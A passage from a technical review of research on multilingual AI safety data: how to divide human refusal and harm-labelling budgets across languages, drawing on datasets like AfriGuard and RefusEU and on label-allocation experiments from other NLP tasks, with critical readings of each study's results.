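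Agreement between annotators was very high, averaging 0.985 for safe against unsafe and 0.977 for the category after correction for chance. Oromo was lowest on both, at 0.947 and 0.924. But these scores come from after a second round. Where agreement was low, the organisers told the annotators and asked them to review their work, without saying which prompts were in dispute. The first-round scores would be a better guide to the cost of a usable label, but the paper does not report them.

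The prompts were also easy to tell apart because Grok 3 was told to write only benign requests and highly dangerous or illegal ones. *AfriGuard*'s Amharic annotators reached an agreement of 0.975 on safe versus unsafe, whereas the *TukaBench* raters found model replies in the same language hard to classify. Difficulty seems to depend on the task at least as much as on the language. Agreement also does not guarantee good material. The Wolof annotators agreed on every label but found only 85% of the scenarios plausible, compared with at least 98.9% in the other nine languages.

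The researchers then fine-tuned small models on prompts paired with suitable responses, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored how well the new replies handled risk, from 0 to 100. In the African languages, Cohere's Tiny Aya Earth improved from 50.3 to 68.7. AfriqueQwen3.5 4B, a model adapted to African languages, improved from 50.5 to 73.9, but its score for cultural understanding fell from 58.2 to 47.8. When the researchers changed the format of the training data so that AfriqueQwen learned to state a safety label and category before replying, its risk score fell to 38.5.

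These results don't show how much the human labels contributed. *AfriGuard* has about 9,600 training prompts in African languages, but the fine-tuning used 46,306 examples, including English versions and synthetic prompts that no annotator had checked. All ten languages also went into the same training run, so the experiment can't show how a different division of the labels would have performed.

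The project also produced a small classifier that detects refusals. It scored above 90 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed refusals and false alarms, while an existing classifier scored below 70. The comparison favoured the new classifier because its training and test examples came from the same process, and because the older one did not cover African languages and cut off long replies. Still, such a tool could reduce the number of replies that people have to read.

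Replacing human labelers with a general-purpose model can be harder outside English. When used as a judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash blocked or failed on 36% of unsafe prompts in African languages and 5% in English. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never did so, and human reviewers in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba agreed with 87% to 96% of its labels.

### What the surveys count

Yong and colleagues surveyed safety research from the Association for Computational Linguistics' conferences and workshops from 2020 to 2024. They searched abstracts for the words "safe" and "safety", read nearly 300 publications, and discarded 28% as irrelevant. For the rest, they recorded the topic and the languages studied. On samples that two people coded, average agreement was between 0.80 and 0.96, depending on the question.

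English-only papers outnumbered all others by five in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the second most studied language. Smaller languages mostly appeared in comparisons of many languages. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in only one paper, along with about 30 other languages. Half of the English-only papers did not mention that they studied English.

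In their survey, Yong and colleagues recommend reporting the worst language's score beside the average. In one set of older results, ChatGPT had a higher average harmlessness score than Google's PaLM-2 but a lower worst-language score. They also want developers to warn users when a model has had no safety training in their language. For training data, they suggest having models generate examples from written principles about local harms, with native speakers checking both the principles and the examples.

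Paper counts are a weak guide to spending, since a paper may involve no human labels. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies in more detail and found that only four relied entirely on human evaluation. It attributes this to the cost and complexity of such evaluation. Most of the 43 studies only tested models, and only six fine-tuned any. Neither survey covers companies' private data, which probably accounts for most of the spending.

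### What developers disclose

Yong and colleagues also looked at 24 highly ranked models whose developers had published a technical report. Twenty of them supported many languages, but only five reports described both safety training and red-teaming in several languages. Red-teaming means having people try to make a model misbehave. The count dates from spring 2025, so it excludes newer models, and some companies may have done such work without reporting it.

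The survey cites Meta, Cohere and OpenAI for multilingual safety work but does not list how it classified each of the 24 models, so the position of Anthropic, Google and Mistral is unclear. Meta published red-teaming results for Llama 3 in eight languages, six of them high-resource. Other developers have since adapted the model to languages outside that list, such as Indonesian. At Cohere, Aakanksha and colleagues had native speakers write prompts in English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino. According to Peppin and colleagues, Mistral claims support for only a handful of languages, but people use its models in many more.

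Neither Yong and colleagues nor Peppin and colleagues cite a developer that states a rule for dividing human safety work among languages. Meta's account of Llama 3 comes closest, but it describes only how Meta added data in rounds, not how it weighed one language against another.

Public datasets tend to give every language about the same number of items. *PolyGuard* had people check 50 items per language, and Cohere had native speakers write similar numbers of prompts in each of its languages. *AfriGuard* has nearly 2,000 prompts each in Swahili, which has 71 to 106 million speakers, and Wolof, which has 5 million, so Wolof gets at least 14 times as many prompts per speaker. Equal numbers make sense in a test set, because they let developers measure harm rates about equally precisely in every language, but they make less sense in training data, where languages differ in how much data they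 need and how much they gain from each other's data. *AfriGuard* nevertheless divides its training prompts equally too.

Some human testing doesn't come out of a developer's label budget. *Red Teaming for Trust*, by Kundu, Tan and colleagues, describes a late 2024 challenge that brought together 54 people from academic and research institutions in nine Asia-Pacific countries.

### Whether to pay for native annotation

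Peppin and colleagues, most of whom work at Cohere, want policymakers to fund long-term annotation in endangered languages. They argue that the language gap reinforces itself because developers can use models to generate training data and judge replies, but these methods are reliable only in languages the models already write well. Other languages fall further behind unless people supply the data.

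Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues (2024) add in *Translating Safety*, an earlier Cohere policy paper, that harmful prompts can lose their harmful intent or become meaningless in translation. Long-term funding may also be needed, because offensive language changes and a single round of collection may capture only a few people's views. In the Aya data, a handful of contributors often wrote most of the material in a language, so the French data might reflect France but not Senegal or Québec.

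However, Cohere's own results are good evidence for cheaper methods. To make its Aya 101 model safer, the company had another model write refusals to existing public harmful prompts, then machine-translated them into 101 languages. Human experts found that this cut harmful replies to adversarial prompts by 78% to 89%, although *Translating Safety* notes that the model's general output quality fell. Peppin and colleagues conclude that mixing human, synthetic and translated data extends coverage better than putting human annotation first. The Aya collection contains a little over 200,000 human annotations among 513 million prompts and completions.

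Machine translation can also be accurate enough to need little checking. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) translated harmful questions about technology with Google Translate, had an annotator proofread 100 in each language, and found about 97% agreement. *AfriGuard* also used Google's service but doesn't report how many translations its annotators corrected, a figure that would help show whether the checking was worth the money.

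If a native label costs $1 and a machine-translated one costs a cent, the translated label is the better buy if it is worth more than a hundredth as much as the native one. It very likely is for requests about fraud or explosives, but it may be worth nothing for local harms. The Aya 101 result provides little evidence about local harms, because the training started from existing prompts.

Refusal labels alone will probably achieve little in endangered languages, because models have seen hardly any text in them. But the recommendation covers annotated data in general, which could also help models learn these languages.

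Public funding also spares developers from each paying to recruit and train a team, because all of them can use the data once the funder publishes it. *AfriGuard* had this kind of support from the Lacuna Fund and Google.org. Native annotation in Wolof could therefore be a good use of public money even if it is a poor purchase for one company with a fixed budget.

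## Experiments that divide a labelling budget across languages for other tasks

Several research groups have fixed a budget of labels and compared the equal division among languages common in public datasets with other divisions. Their tasks include answering questions about a passage and named-entity recognition (marking the names of people, places and organisations in a text), but not refusal. A developer of refusal training would want the same comparison for refusal labels.

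Labels for refusal may transfer better between languages than labels for these tasks. A model that marks names has to learn what names look like in each language, whereas a chat model that refuses to explain bomb-making in English may only need to recognise the same request in Hindi. If so, how the budget is divided would matter less. But refusal labels in one language can also raise over-refusal or the harm rate in another, whereas extra labels seldom lower scores much on the other tasks. Most of the experiments also used small models that classify or mark up text instead of writing it.

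### One language or many

Debnath, Rajabi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards More Equitable Question Answering Systems*, started with a small multilingual model that had already learned the task from English questions and their machine translations. They then allocated a budget of 4,500 labelled questions to one language, to three languages or equally to all of them. They tried seven languages for the one-language allocation and seven random selections for the three-language allocation. The scores are F1, which here measures how closely the model's answer matches the correct one, from 0 to 100.

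| Labels bought | Average F1 outside English | Gap between best and worst language |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 30.2 |
| 4,500 in one language | 72.3 | 17.1 |
| 1,500 in each of three languages | 74.5 | 18.6 |
| 500 in every language | 78.7 | 11.1 |
| 4,500 in every language | 79.9 | 8.3 |

The equal division had the highest average and the smallest gap of the three. Its gap is probably smaller relative to the others than the table suggests, because the gaps for one and three languages were calculated from scores averaged over seven runs, and averaging removes part of the gap within each run. Buying 4,500 labels in every language, a budget at least eight times as large, raised the average by only 1.2 points.

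The first few labels in each language helped the most. In a version without the translated questions, the average rose from 58.0 to 64.2 with ten labels per language, to 68.5 with 50 and to 76.7 with 500. If refusal training has a similar curve, a few hundred labels in each of many languages would be a better use of the budget than several thousand in one, unless the cost of setting up the extra teams cancels the benefit.

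These experiments measure the budget in labels rather than money, but the price of a label can differ between languages. In *xPQA* (2023), a dataset of questions about products in 12 languages, judging whether a text answered a question cost $0.09 in Chinese, $0.13 in Hindi and $0.38 in Korean.

The benefit of spreading labels also depends on the task. Moniz, Patra and Gormley (2022), in *On Efficiently Acquiring Annotations for Multilingual Models*, compared spending the whole budget on one language with spreading it across several. For deciding whether a product review was positive, training on French alone gave an average accuracy of 72.5% across four languages, German alone gave 66.2%, and the mixture gave 73.8%. For identifying the grammatical links between words, English alone scored 67.2, Japanese alone scored 31.8, and a mixture of five languages scored 77.8.

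Moniz and colleagues suggest that tasks about meaning are less specific to one language than tasks about grammar. Recognising a harmful request is mostly about meaning, so the product-review experiment may be the better guide to refusal. Its results suggest that labels in one well-chosen language could work nearly as well as labels in a mixture. However, all four languages in that experiment were high-resource, so it cannot show whether French labels would help as much with Yoruba.

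### Calculating a better division

Khanuja and colleagues tried to improve on the equal division by predicting what each further label would achieve. Their task was named-entity recognition. They bought labels in seven source languages (Bengali, English, Hindi, Malayalam, Marathi, Tamil and Urdu) and tested in ten target languages, which were the same seven plus Gujarati, Punjabi and Telugu. The method works as follows:

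1. Fine-tune the model on one source language at a time, and test it in all ten target languages after every 320 training examples.
2. For each source language $s$ and target language $t$, fit a power-law curve to the scores, $P_{s,t}(x) = a_{s,t} + b_{s,t}\,x^{-c_{s,t}}$, where $x$ is the number of labels in $s$. With a negative $b$, the score rises towards $a$ at a decreasing rate.
3. Starting with no labels, predict for each source language how much one more label would raise the speaker-weighted score and lower the Gini coefficient.
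4. Buy the label for which the sum of these two improvements is largest.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out.

If $x_s$ is the number of labels already bought in $s$, $d_t$ the weight of target language $t$ and $G_s$ the Gini coefficient of the predicted scores, the value of the next label in $s$ is

$$\Delta_s = \sum_t d_t\,\big[P_{s,t}(x_s+1) - P_{s,t}(x_s)\big] + \big[G_s(x_s) - G_s(x_s+1)\big]$$

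This is a greedy algorithm, because it always takes the best next step without looking further ahead. Khanuja and colleagues tested it with XLM-R, which covers about 100 languages, and MuRIL, which specialises in Indian languages. The table gives the speaker-weighted score out of 100. There were only 5,000 Hindi training examples, so the largest budget has no Hindi result.

| Budget | Model | English only | Hindi only | Equal division | Greedy division |
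|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | XLM-R | 54.0 | 66.2 | 65.4 | 65.3 |
| 1,000 | MuRIL | 60.4 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 73.6 |
| 5,000 | XLM-R | 59.4 | 74.4 | 75.4 | 75.7 |
| 5,000 | MuRIL | 65.4 | 74.8 | 78.2 | 78.3 |
| 10,000 | XLM-R | 59.0 | – | 77.6 | 77.6 |
| 10,000 | MuRIL | 70.5 | – | 79.6 | 79.9 |

The greedy division scored higher than the equal division in three cases, the same in one and lower in two, and the difference was never more than half a point. The paper claims that the greedy division scored higher in five of six cases. That count fits only a comparison with English-only and Hindi-only training, where the greedy division scored lower once, against 1,000 Hindi labels with XLM-R. The equal division also scored higher in five of those six comparisons. These results therefore give little support to the paper's conclusion that the greedy division outperforms the equal one.

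The evidence against buying only English labels is much stronger. With MuRIL, 1,000 labels divided equally among seven languages scored 74.1, while 10,000 English labels scored 70.5. With XLM-R, the scores were 65.4 and 59.0. For this task, the mixed-language labels would therefore be the better purchase even at ten times the price per label.

### Why the calculated division was nearly equal

At a budget of 10,000, an equal division gives each source language 1,429 labels. For MuRIL, the greedy algorithm gave each language between 1,308 labels (Bengali) and 1,545 (Urdu). Hindi received 1,396, although it has 44% of the weight in the speaker-weighted score. When Khanuja and colleagues weighted all languages equally, Hindi received 1,379, only 17 fewer, although the choice of weights can reverse the ranking of two plans. One likely reason for the small change is that the weights apply to the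 target languages, and labels in every source language raise the scores in all of them.

The method also favours an equal division. It predicts the effect of another Marathi label from the number of Marathi labels alone, as if the model had not seen any Hindi ones. The predicted benefit of another label in a language therefore falls only when the algorithm buys labels in that language, and the algorithm then moves on to another language. If labels in all seven languages were perfect substitutes, the seven sets of curves would be identical and the algorithm would divide the budget equally, although any other division would be just as good. The nearly equal result is therefore weak evidence that the best division is nearly equal.

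Some of the fitted curves may also be unreliable beyond the range of the data. Most of the curves match the measured scores well, but for MuRIL, the curve for the effect of Marathi labels on Urdu has a ceiling of 4.3, although a perfect score is 1. The recommended shares also changed with the budget. For MuRIL, Urdu received the fewest labels of any language with a budget of 5,000 labels and the most with 10,000.

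The method would be expensive for safety labels because fitting the curves requires labels in every source language before the algorithm can allocate the budget. In the paper's example, a language has 5,000 labels for fitting, more than three times the number the algorithm then allocated to any language. A developer could fit the curves to a smaller pilot sample, but pilot estimates varied widely when Rolf and colleagues used them to divide book reviews.

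The inequality results are not very informative. Khanuja and colleagues report a Gini coefficient between 0.58 and 0.61 for every division, model and budget. This figure includes the 13 languages with no test data for this task. If those languages count as zero, the coefficient is at least 13/23, or about 0.57, even when all ten tested languages score the same. Results for other tasks suggest that the paper counts untested languages this way. On a task with test data in three languages, the lowest possible value would be 20/23, or 0.87, and the reported values for the larger models are 0.87 or 0.88. The greedy algorithm uses only the ten target languages in its calculation, so the zeros affect the reported inequality but not the allocation.

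### Languages with no labels of their own

A developer who cannot find annotators in Yoruba has to decide which other languages to buy labels in. Idris, Eiselen and Mitra (2026), in *Budget-Xfer*, studied this problem for Hausa, Yoruba and Swahili. They trained models on other languages only, for named-entity recognition and for deciding whether a text is positive, negative or neutral (sentiment). They compared four rules:

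- spend everything on the language most similar to the target;
- choose the five most similar languages, and give more labels to the more similar ones;
- choose five languages at random, with equal numbers of labels;
- choose five languages that are similar to the target but not too similar to each other.

The similarity measure was how closely a model's internal representations of a sentence and its translation matched, compared with those of unrelated sentences. There were 288 training runs, covering two tasks, three target languages, two budgets, two models and four rules, with three repetitions of each combination.

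On their main model, the single-language rule had an average F1 of 0.472 (on a scale from 0 to 1), compared with 0.572 for the rules that use several languages. Idris and colleagues conclude that one should always use several. But the comparison did not hold the amount of data fixed, because the single language often had too few labelled sentences to use up the budget. On average, the single-language runs used only 57% of it. For sentiment in Hausa, for example, the most similar language was Swahili, which had 1,810 sentences, 36% of the smaller budget of 5,000.

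For sentiment in Swahili, the most similar language was Hausa, which had enough data to fill the budget. The single-language rule did best there, scoring 0.553 at the smaller budget against 0.505 for the next-best rule. This is only one task in one target language, but it suggests that the shortage of data caused much of the single-language rule's poor average. A developer who can commission more labels in a language doesn't face that shortage, so the experiment gives little reason to avoid buying all the labels in one language.

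The three rules that use several languages had similar averages (0.581, 0.577 and 0.558), and direct comparisons found no significant differences between them, but each comparison used only nine pairs of results. For sentiment at the smaller budget, the 95% confidence interval for random selection ran from 0.18 worse to 0.02 better than selecting the five most similar languages. A difference of 0.18 would matter a great deal, so the result is closer to unresolved than to a tie. The rules' performance also varied by target language, which the averages don't show. In named-entity recognition at the smaller budget, the rule that avoids similar sources gave the best result for Hausa (0.716) and the worst for Yoruba (0.490, against 0.550 for the five most similar languages).

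### Measuring transfer between every pair of languages

Similarity between languages is only a stand-in for transfer, which researchers can measure directly by training on one language and testing on another. Doing this for every pair gives a transfer matrix. *ATLAS* (2025) measured one for all 1,444 pairs of 38 languages, in a study of 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters.

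If a developer had such a matrix for refusal, the formula for two languages would extend to any number:

$$e_l = \sum_{k} t_{kl}\, n_k, \qquad t_{ll} = 1$$

Here $t_{kl}$ is the transfer coefficient from language $k$ to language $l$. If a Hindi label were worth 0.6 Marathi labels and 0.5 Urdu labels, 1,000 Hindi labels would count as 600 in Marathi and 500 in Urdu. The developer could then search for the best allocation without training a model for each candidate.

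The *ATLAS* matrix can't simply replace these coefficients, because it concerns pre-training. One language can help a model predict text in another because they share vocabulary or grammar, but that may have little to do with whether a refusal carries over. The formula also assumes that contributions from different languages add up. If Hindi and Marathi labels contain much the same information, buying both will help Urdu less than the formula predicts.

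A matrix for refusal would still be fairly cheap to measure. Ten languages would require ten training runs, one per source language, with each model tested in all ten languages. The main expense would be the labels for those runs and the human checks on the test results.

### Letting the model choose the next examples

Another approach lets the model's uncertainty determine the division. In active learning, the model makes predictions on unlabelled examples, and people then label the ones on which it was least confident. Moniz and colleagues pooled the unlabelled examples from all languages, added labels in three rounds and retrained the model each time. Each language's share of the labels therefore depended on how many of its examples were among the model's least confident predictions.

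In named-entity recognition, the model at first selected more English text. It later selected more Spanish and German, where its scores were furthest below what it could reach with all the available data. By the end, the shortfall was similar in every language, although the procedure was not explicitly designed to equalise it. This resembles the worst-case objective, except that the shortfall is measured against what is achievable in each language.

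Choosing where to spend the labelling budget improved the average score only modestly over spending it at random, from 79.1 to 80.5 in named-entity recognition and from 73.8% to 74.0% on product reviews. Most of the benefit came from training one model on all languages instead of a separate model for each, which had added 4.0 and 6.1 points on the same tasks.

Choosing the right examples within a language can save more. *Semantic Parsing in Limited Resource Conditions* (2023), a thesis on turning sentences into formal queries, describes a method that selects representative sentences for people to translate from a high-resource language. When people translated 32% of the available sentences, the resulting model performed about as well as one trained on human translations of all of them.

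For refusal training, selecting the examples on which the model has low confidence may pick the wrong ones to label. A model that fails to recognise a harmful request in Yoruba may answer it with complete confidence, so the procedure would miss the example that most needs a label. If a separate safety classifier works in Yoruba, a developer could instead select requests that the classifier flags as harmful but the model answers.

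### How wide the near-optimal region is

The equal and greedy divisions in the Indian-language experiment were almost identical, so their similar scores don't show how far a developer can move from the best division without scoring much lower. That requires testing divisions that differ widely. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) did so in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, but they divided the budget between stages of training rather than languages. Part went to examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the rest went to examples for a later stage of preference training or reinforcement learning.

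Let $r$ be the share of the budget that goes to supervised fine-tuning and $P(r)$ the performance that results. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$, they define the near-optimal region as

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \Big\{\, r \in [0,1] : P(r) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\max_{r'} P(r') \Big\}$$

If the best division scores 80 and the tolerance is 10%, every division that scores at least 72 is in the region. The researchers tested shares of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% on mathematics, following instructions, summarising and general helpfulness. They measured the region's width as the distance between the lowest and highest acceptable share. With models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and a tolerance of 10%, the region covered 55% to 75% of the possible range on most tasks. The region was generally wider for larger models.

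The region can also be very narrow. In one variant, Wang and colleagues counted the budget in computing time, so that a preference example cost about twice as much as a supervised one. These are the widths for Llama models on mathematics, where 0 means that only one of the tested shares was acceptable:

| Model size | 2% tolerance | 5% tolerance | 10% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
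| 3 billion | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| 8 billion | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

When supervised examples were the more expensive kind, the region instead widened as the price difference grew. So a developer who finds that the division hardly matters at equal prices can't assume the same when Yoruba labels cost three times as much as English ones.

The growth with model size partly results from the definition. A larger model usually has a higher best score, so a tolerance of 10% allows a larger absolute loss. With a fixed margin in points, the region for Llama on mathematics narrowed as the model grew.

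A relative tolerance is also too loose for safety. If the best division gives safe responses to 95% of harmful requests, a 10% tolerance counts any division that reaches 85.5% as near-optimal. The harm rate could then rise from 5% to 14.5%, almost three times as high. For refusal, the tolerance should be set in percentage points of harm rate, with a separate tolerance for over-refusal.

An equal division can fall outside the region of acceptable shares, even when that region is wide. On helpfulness with Llama models, a 50:50 split fell within the 5% tolerance in only 20% of the cases tested. Shares that worked on the smallest model also worked on larger ones in 95% of cases. Across all tasks, the middle of the small model's region was an acceptable share for the larger model 94.3% of the time. Trying divisions on a small model from the same family may therefore rule out bad divisions of safety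 labels with less compute, although nobody seems to have tested this for languages.

Two features of the study limit what a developer can copy. The main analysis leaves out budgets below 5,000 examples because results there were noisy and the ranking of the divisions fluctuated, but many safety-label purchases are smaller than that. The method also relies on having only two stages, so that five training runs cover the whole range in steps of 25%. With ten languages, the same steps give 715 possible divisions, so a developer could test only a few, even with a small model.

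## Refusal-training experiments that vary the training languages

A direct test of the budget question would fix the number of safety labels, divide them among languages in several ways, train the same model on each division and compare the harm rates. Three searches of the preprint server arXiv found no such experiment, but the search was narrow, so one may exist elsewhere.

Some studies have part of this design. Yoon and colleagues trained two matched copies of a model on the same 60,000 ordinary examples in six languages. They added safety data for one copy and 20,000 more ordinary examples for the other. This isolates the effect of having safety data, but not the effect of how the data are divided among languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues come closer because they trained the same models on refusals in different sets of languages.

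### Adding languages in RefusEU

Krasnodębska and colleagues' dataset, RefusEU, is synthetic. Its questions cover 14 categories of harm in ten styles, such as slang and role play. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a refusal to each question, and a copy of the model modified not to refuse wrote a harmful answer. The experiment therefore tested only synthetic labels, and human labels might transfer differently between languages.

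The human audit of the data suggests that examples in some languages were less informative than in others. A reviewer read 100 examples per language in English translation and found that every chosen response was a safe refusal. The rejected response was supposed to be dangerous, and it was in 93 of the English examples, but in only 75 of the Italian, 63 of the French and 57 of the German. Many German examples therefore gave the model a weaker contrast to learn from.

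The researchers started from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters that other developers had already modified to remove refusals, so that earlier safety training would not hide the effect of the new examples. Averaged over the 12 languages, these models gave harmful answers to 59% and 68% of the harmful test questions, respectively. The test had 1,400 questions in each language.

Each training condition used 2,889 examples per language. The Balanced condition used all 12 languages (34,668 examples), High-Res Only used six (17,334), English Only used one (2,889) and No English used the other 11 (31,779). The table gives the harm rates after training, in percent.

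| Language | 8B: Balanced | 8B: High-Res Only | 8B: English Only | 8B: No English | 70B: Balanced | 70B: High-Res Only | 70B: English Only | 70B: No English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| German | 0.7 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Italian | 2.4 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| French | 1.3 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
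| Spanish | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Portuguese | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Polish | 5.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 8.3 |
| Czech | 3.2 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Slovak | 9.2 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.7 | 5.8 | 13.5 | 0.4 |
| Slovenian | 1.8 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 11.1 | 19.8 | 4.2 |
| Lithuanian | 6.9 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 0.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 1.9 |
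| Latvian | 8.9 | 5.4 | 6.2 | 5.3 | 1.1 | 6.7 | 7.5 | 1.8 |
| **Average** | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 5.1 | 2.0 |

Balanced was the safest condition for the 70B model, but for the 8B model it had the highest, and therefore least safe, average of the four conditions. English Only did better on the 8B model with a twelfth as many examples. The paper's text nevertheless describes Balanced as the safest condition for both models.

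The comparison between English Only and Balanced also mixes two changes, because Balanced keeps every English label and adds 31,779 in other languages. The drop from 5.1% to 0.5% on the 70B model could come from the wider spread of languages, the larger total, or both. The spread probably matters to some extent. Training on six times as much data, all of it in high-resource languages, lowered the average for the six low-resource languages only from 9.1% to 5.2%. Adding the same amount again in the low-resource languages lowered it to 0.8%, but this also doubled the total.

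RefusEU could support the missing experiment with little extra training. The English Only runs already exist, so each model would need only one more run, on about 241 examples in each of the 12 languages, which again makes 2,889. Repeating the runs a few times would also help, because the paper appears to report one run per condition and some of its figures look like the result of chance variation in training. For example, the 70B model had a harm rate of 8.3% in Polish after No English training, which included 2,889 Polish examples, but only 2.1% after English Only training, which included none.

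Harm rates also don't show whether a model replies in the language of the question. An English refusal to a Slovak question counts as safe, though the user may not understand it. After English-only training, the 8B model often replied in the wrong language, and the share of replies in the language of the question fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian.

The other drawback is over-refusal. The preferred response in every RefusEU example is a refusal, and the researchers tested the models on general knowledge and ordinary writing tasks but not on harmless questions that sound dangerous. Neuwinger and colleagues did test this. They trained on a mixture of refusals and helpful answers, and over-refusal still rose substantially in the Olmo model, though only slightly in Apertus.

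### All the labels in one language

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on each of the other 11 languages alone. With English Only, that makes 12 runs of exactly 2,889 examples each. These runs do hold the total fixed, but they cover only the most extreme allocations, in which one language gets all the examples. The averages below come from the paper's figures for each pair of languages.

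| Training language | Harm rate in that language | Harm rate in that language after English training | Average over 12 languages | Highest harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.5% | 6.2% (Latvian) |
| French | 1.1% | 4.3% | 3.5% | 13.4% (Italian) |
| German | 1.2% | 1.7% | 5.8% | 16.3% (Latvian) |
| Polish | 3.4% | 2.0% | 8.1% | 19.6% (Latvian) |
| Spanish | 0.8% | 0.4% | 8.3% | 23.8% (Latvian) |
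| Czech | 1.2% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 18.8% (Latvian) |
| Slovenian | 1.6% | 2.1% | 10.8% | 18.9% (Latvian) |
| Italian | 4.7% | 2.9% | 10.8% | 25.8% (Latvian) |
| Slovak | 5.0% | 3.6% | 11.2% | 17.6% (English) |
| Portuguese | 4.9% | 0.4% | 11.5% | 26.1% (Latvian) |
| Lithuanian | 5.0% | 3.4% | 15.1% | 26.6% (English) |
| Latvian | 8.1% | 6.2% | 20.8% | 35.0% (English) |

English is the best single training language for both the average and the worst case. In seven of the other 11 languages, including Latvian, English examples reduced harm more than examples in the language itself. If the same is true of human labels, the transfer coefficient from English to those languages would be above 1, and a developer restricted to one language should choose English even if labels cost the same in every language.

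There are several possible reasons for this. Of the four languages with figures above, English had the clearest contrast between chosen and rejected responses, and the model is most capable in English. The model's original safety training may also have lasting effects that English examples strengthen more easily than examples in other languages do. If the model answers a Latvian question with an English refusal, the low harm rate overstates how well it serves Latvian speakers.

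Transfer also depended heavily on direction. The harm rate in Latvian was 6.2% after training in English, but the harm rate in English was 35.0% after training in Latvian. Related languages sometimes helped each other. For example, the harm rate in Portuguese was only 1.9% after training in Spanish, lower than after training in Portuguese itself. The two-language formula's single coefficient $t$ would therefore need a separate value for each direction of each language pair.

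The 70B results are a reason not to rely on these findings for a larger model. From safest to least safe, the conditions rank No English, English Only, High-Res Only and Balanced on the 8B model, but Balanced, No English, High-Res Only and English Only on the 70B model. Trying allocations on a small model first worked well when Wang and colleagues divided a budget between stages of training, but here it would have led a developer to reject Balanced, the safest condition on the 70B model. The differences on the 8B model may be mostly noise, since its averages lie within 1.4 points of each other.

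The conditions differed even less on two public tests of toxic language, where all of them cut the harm rate from about 20% before training to below 5%. This would be consistent with many divisions of the label budget working nearly as well as the best one, at least for harms that are easy to recognise.

### When labels in low-resource languages seemed useless

An earlier experiment found much weaker effects outside the high-resource languages. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) machine-translated a public set of human preference labels from English into nine other languages. Five of the ten languages were high-resource, and the rest were Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Khalkha Mongolian and Urdu. They trained Llama 2 7B on all ten together, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF uses the preference labels to train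 a reward model, which scores replies, and then trains the language model to produce replies that score well.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Harm rate, high-resource | Harm rate, low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| After RLHF as well | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered harm by 20 points in the high-resource languages and by about 10 in the low-resource ones. RLHF then undid part of the gain in both groups. When the researchers fine-tuned on one language at a time, labels in a high-resource language helped only high-resource languages, and labels in a low-resource language helped neither group. On this evidence, a developer who wants to make a model safer for Hausa speakers has little reason to buy labels in either Hausa or English.

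The low-resource result looks even weaker when irrelevant replies are counted. Shen and colleagues' harm rates exclude replies that were nonsensical or missed the point, about three quarters of all replies in the low-resource languages. Multiplying the average harm rate by the share of relevant replies gives a rough harm rate over all requests. This rate was about 20% in low-resource languages both before and after supervised fine-tuning, while in high-resource languages it fell from about 26% to 22%.

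The paper attributes the gap to pre-training. Before safety training, the model was about equally harmful in high-resource and low-resource languages, and the gap appeared afterwards although the safety data were balanced. The paper infers that the model was pre-trained on too little text in the low-resource languages to learn from labels in them. To test this, it repeats the fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 further pre-trained on text in many languages. The harm rate was 2.4 points lower in both groups. The extra pre-training helped a little but did not narrow the gap, so the test only weakly supports the explanation.

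Poor translation is another possible explanation. The reward model picked the better of two responses 63% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49% of the time in low-resource ones, which is no better than chance. Limited pre-training could cause this, but so could translations too garbled to preserve the difference between a good and a bad response. The experiment doesn't show which is responsible. This matters for the labeling budget because native annotators can fix bad translations but not limited pre-training.

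Later results support part of this. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B on a mixture of safety data and multilingual data. The mixture reduced harm compared with multilingual data alone but did not consistently close the gap in low-resource languages.

There is less support for the claim that safety labels in one group of languages cannot help another. Neuwinger and colleagues found gains in languages absent from training that were close to the gains in the training languages. In RefusEU, Latvian examples lowered the Latvian harm rate from 54% to 8%, and English ones lowered it further. These results are consistent with the pre-training explanation, since newer models were trained on more multilingual text, and far more of that text is in Latvian than in Kamba. But developers should not assume that the 2024 result holds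 for current models. It remains uncertain whether labels in other languages help in languages where the model still cannot follow an ordinary instruction.

### Global and local harms

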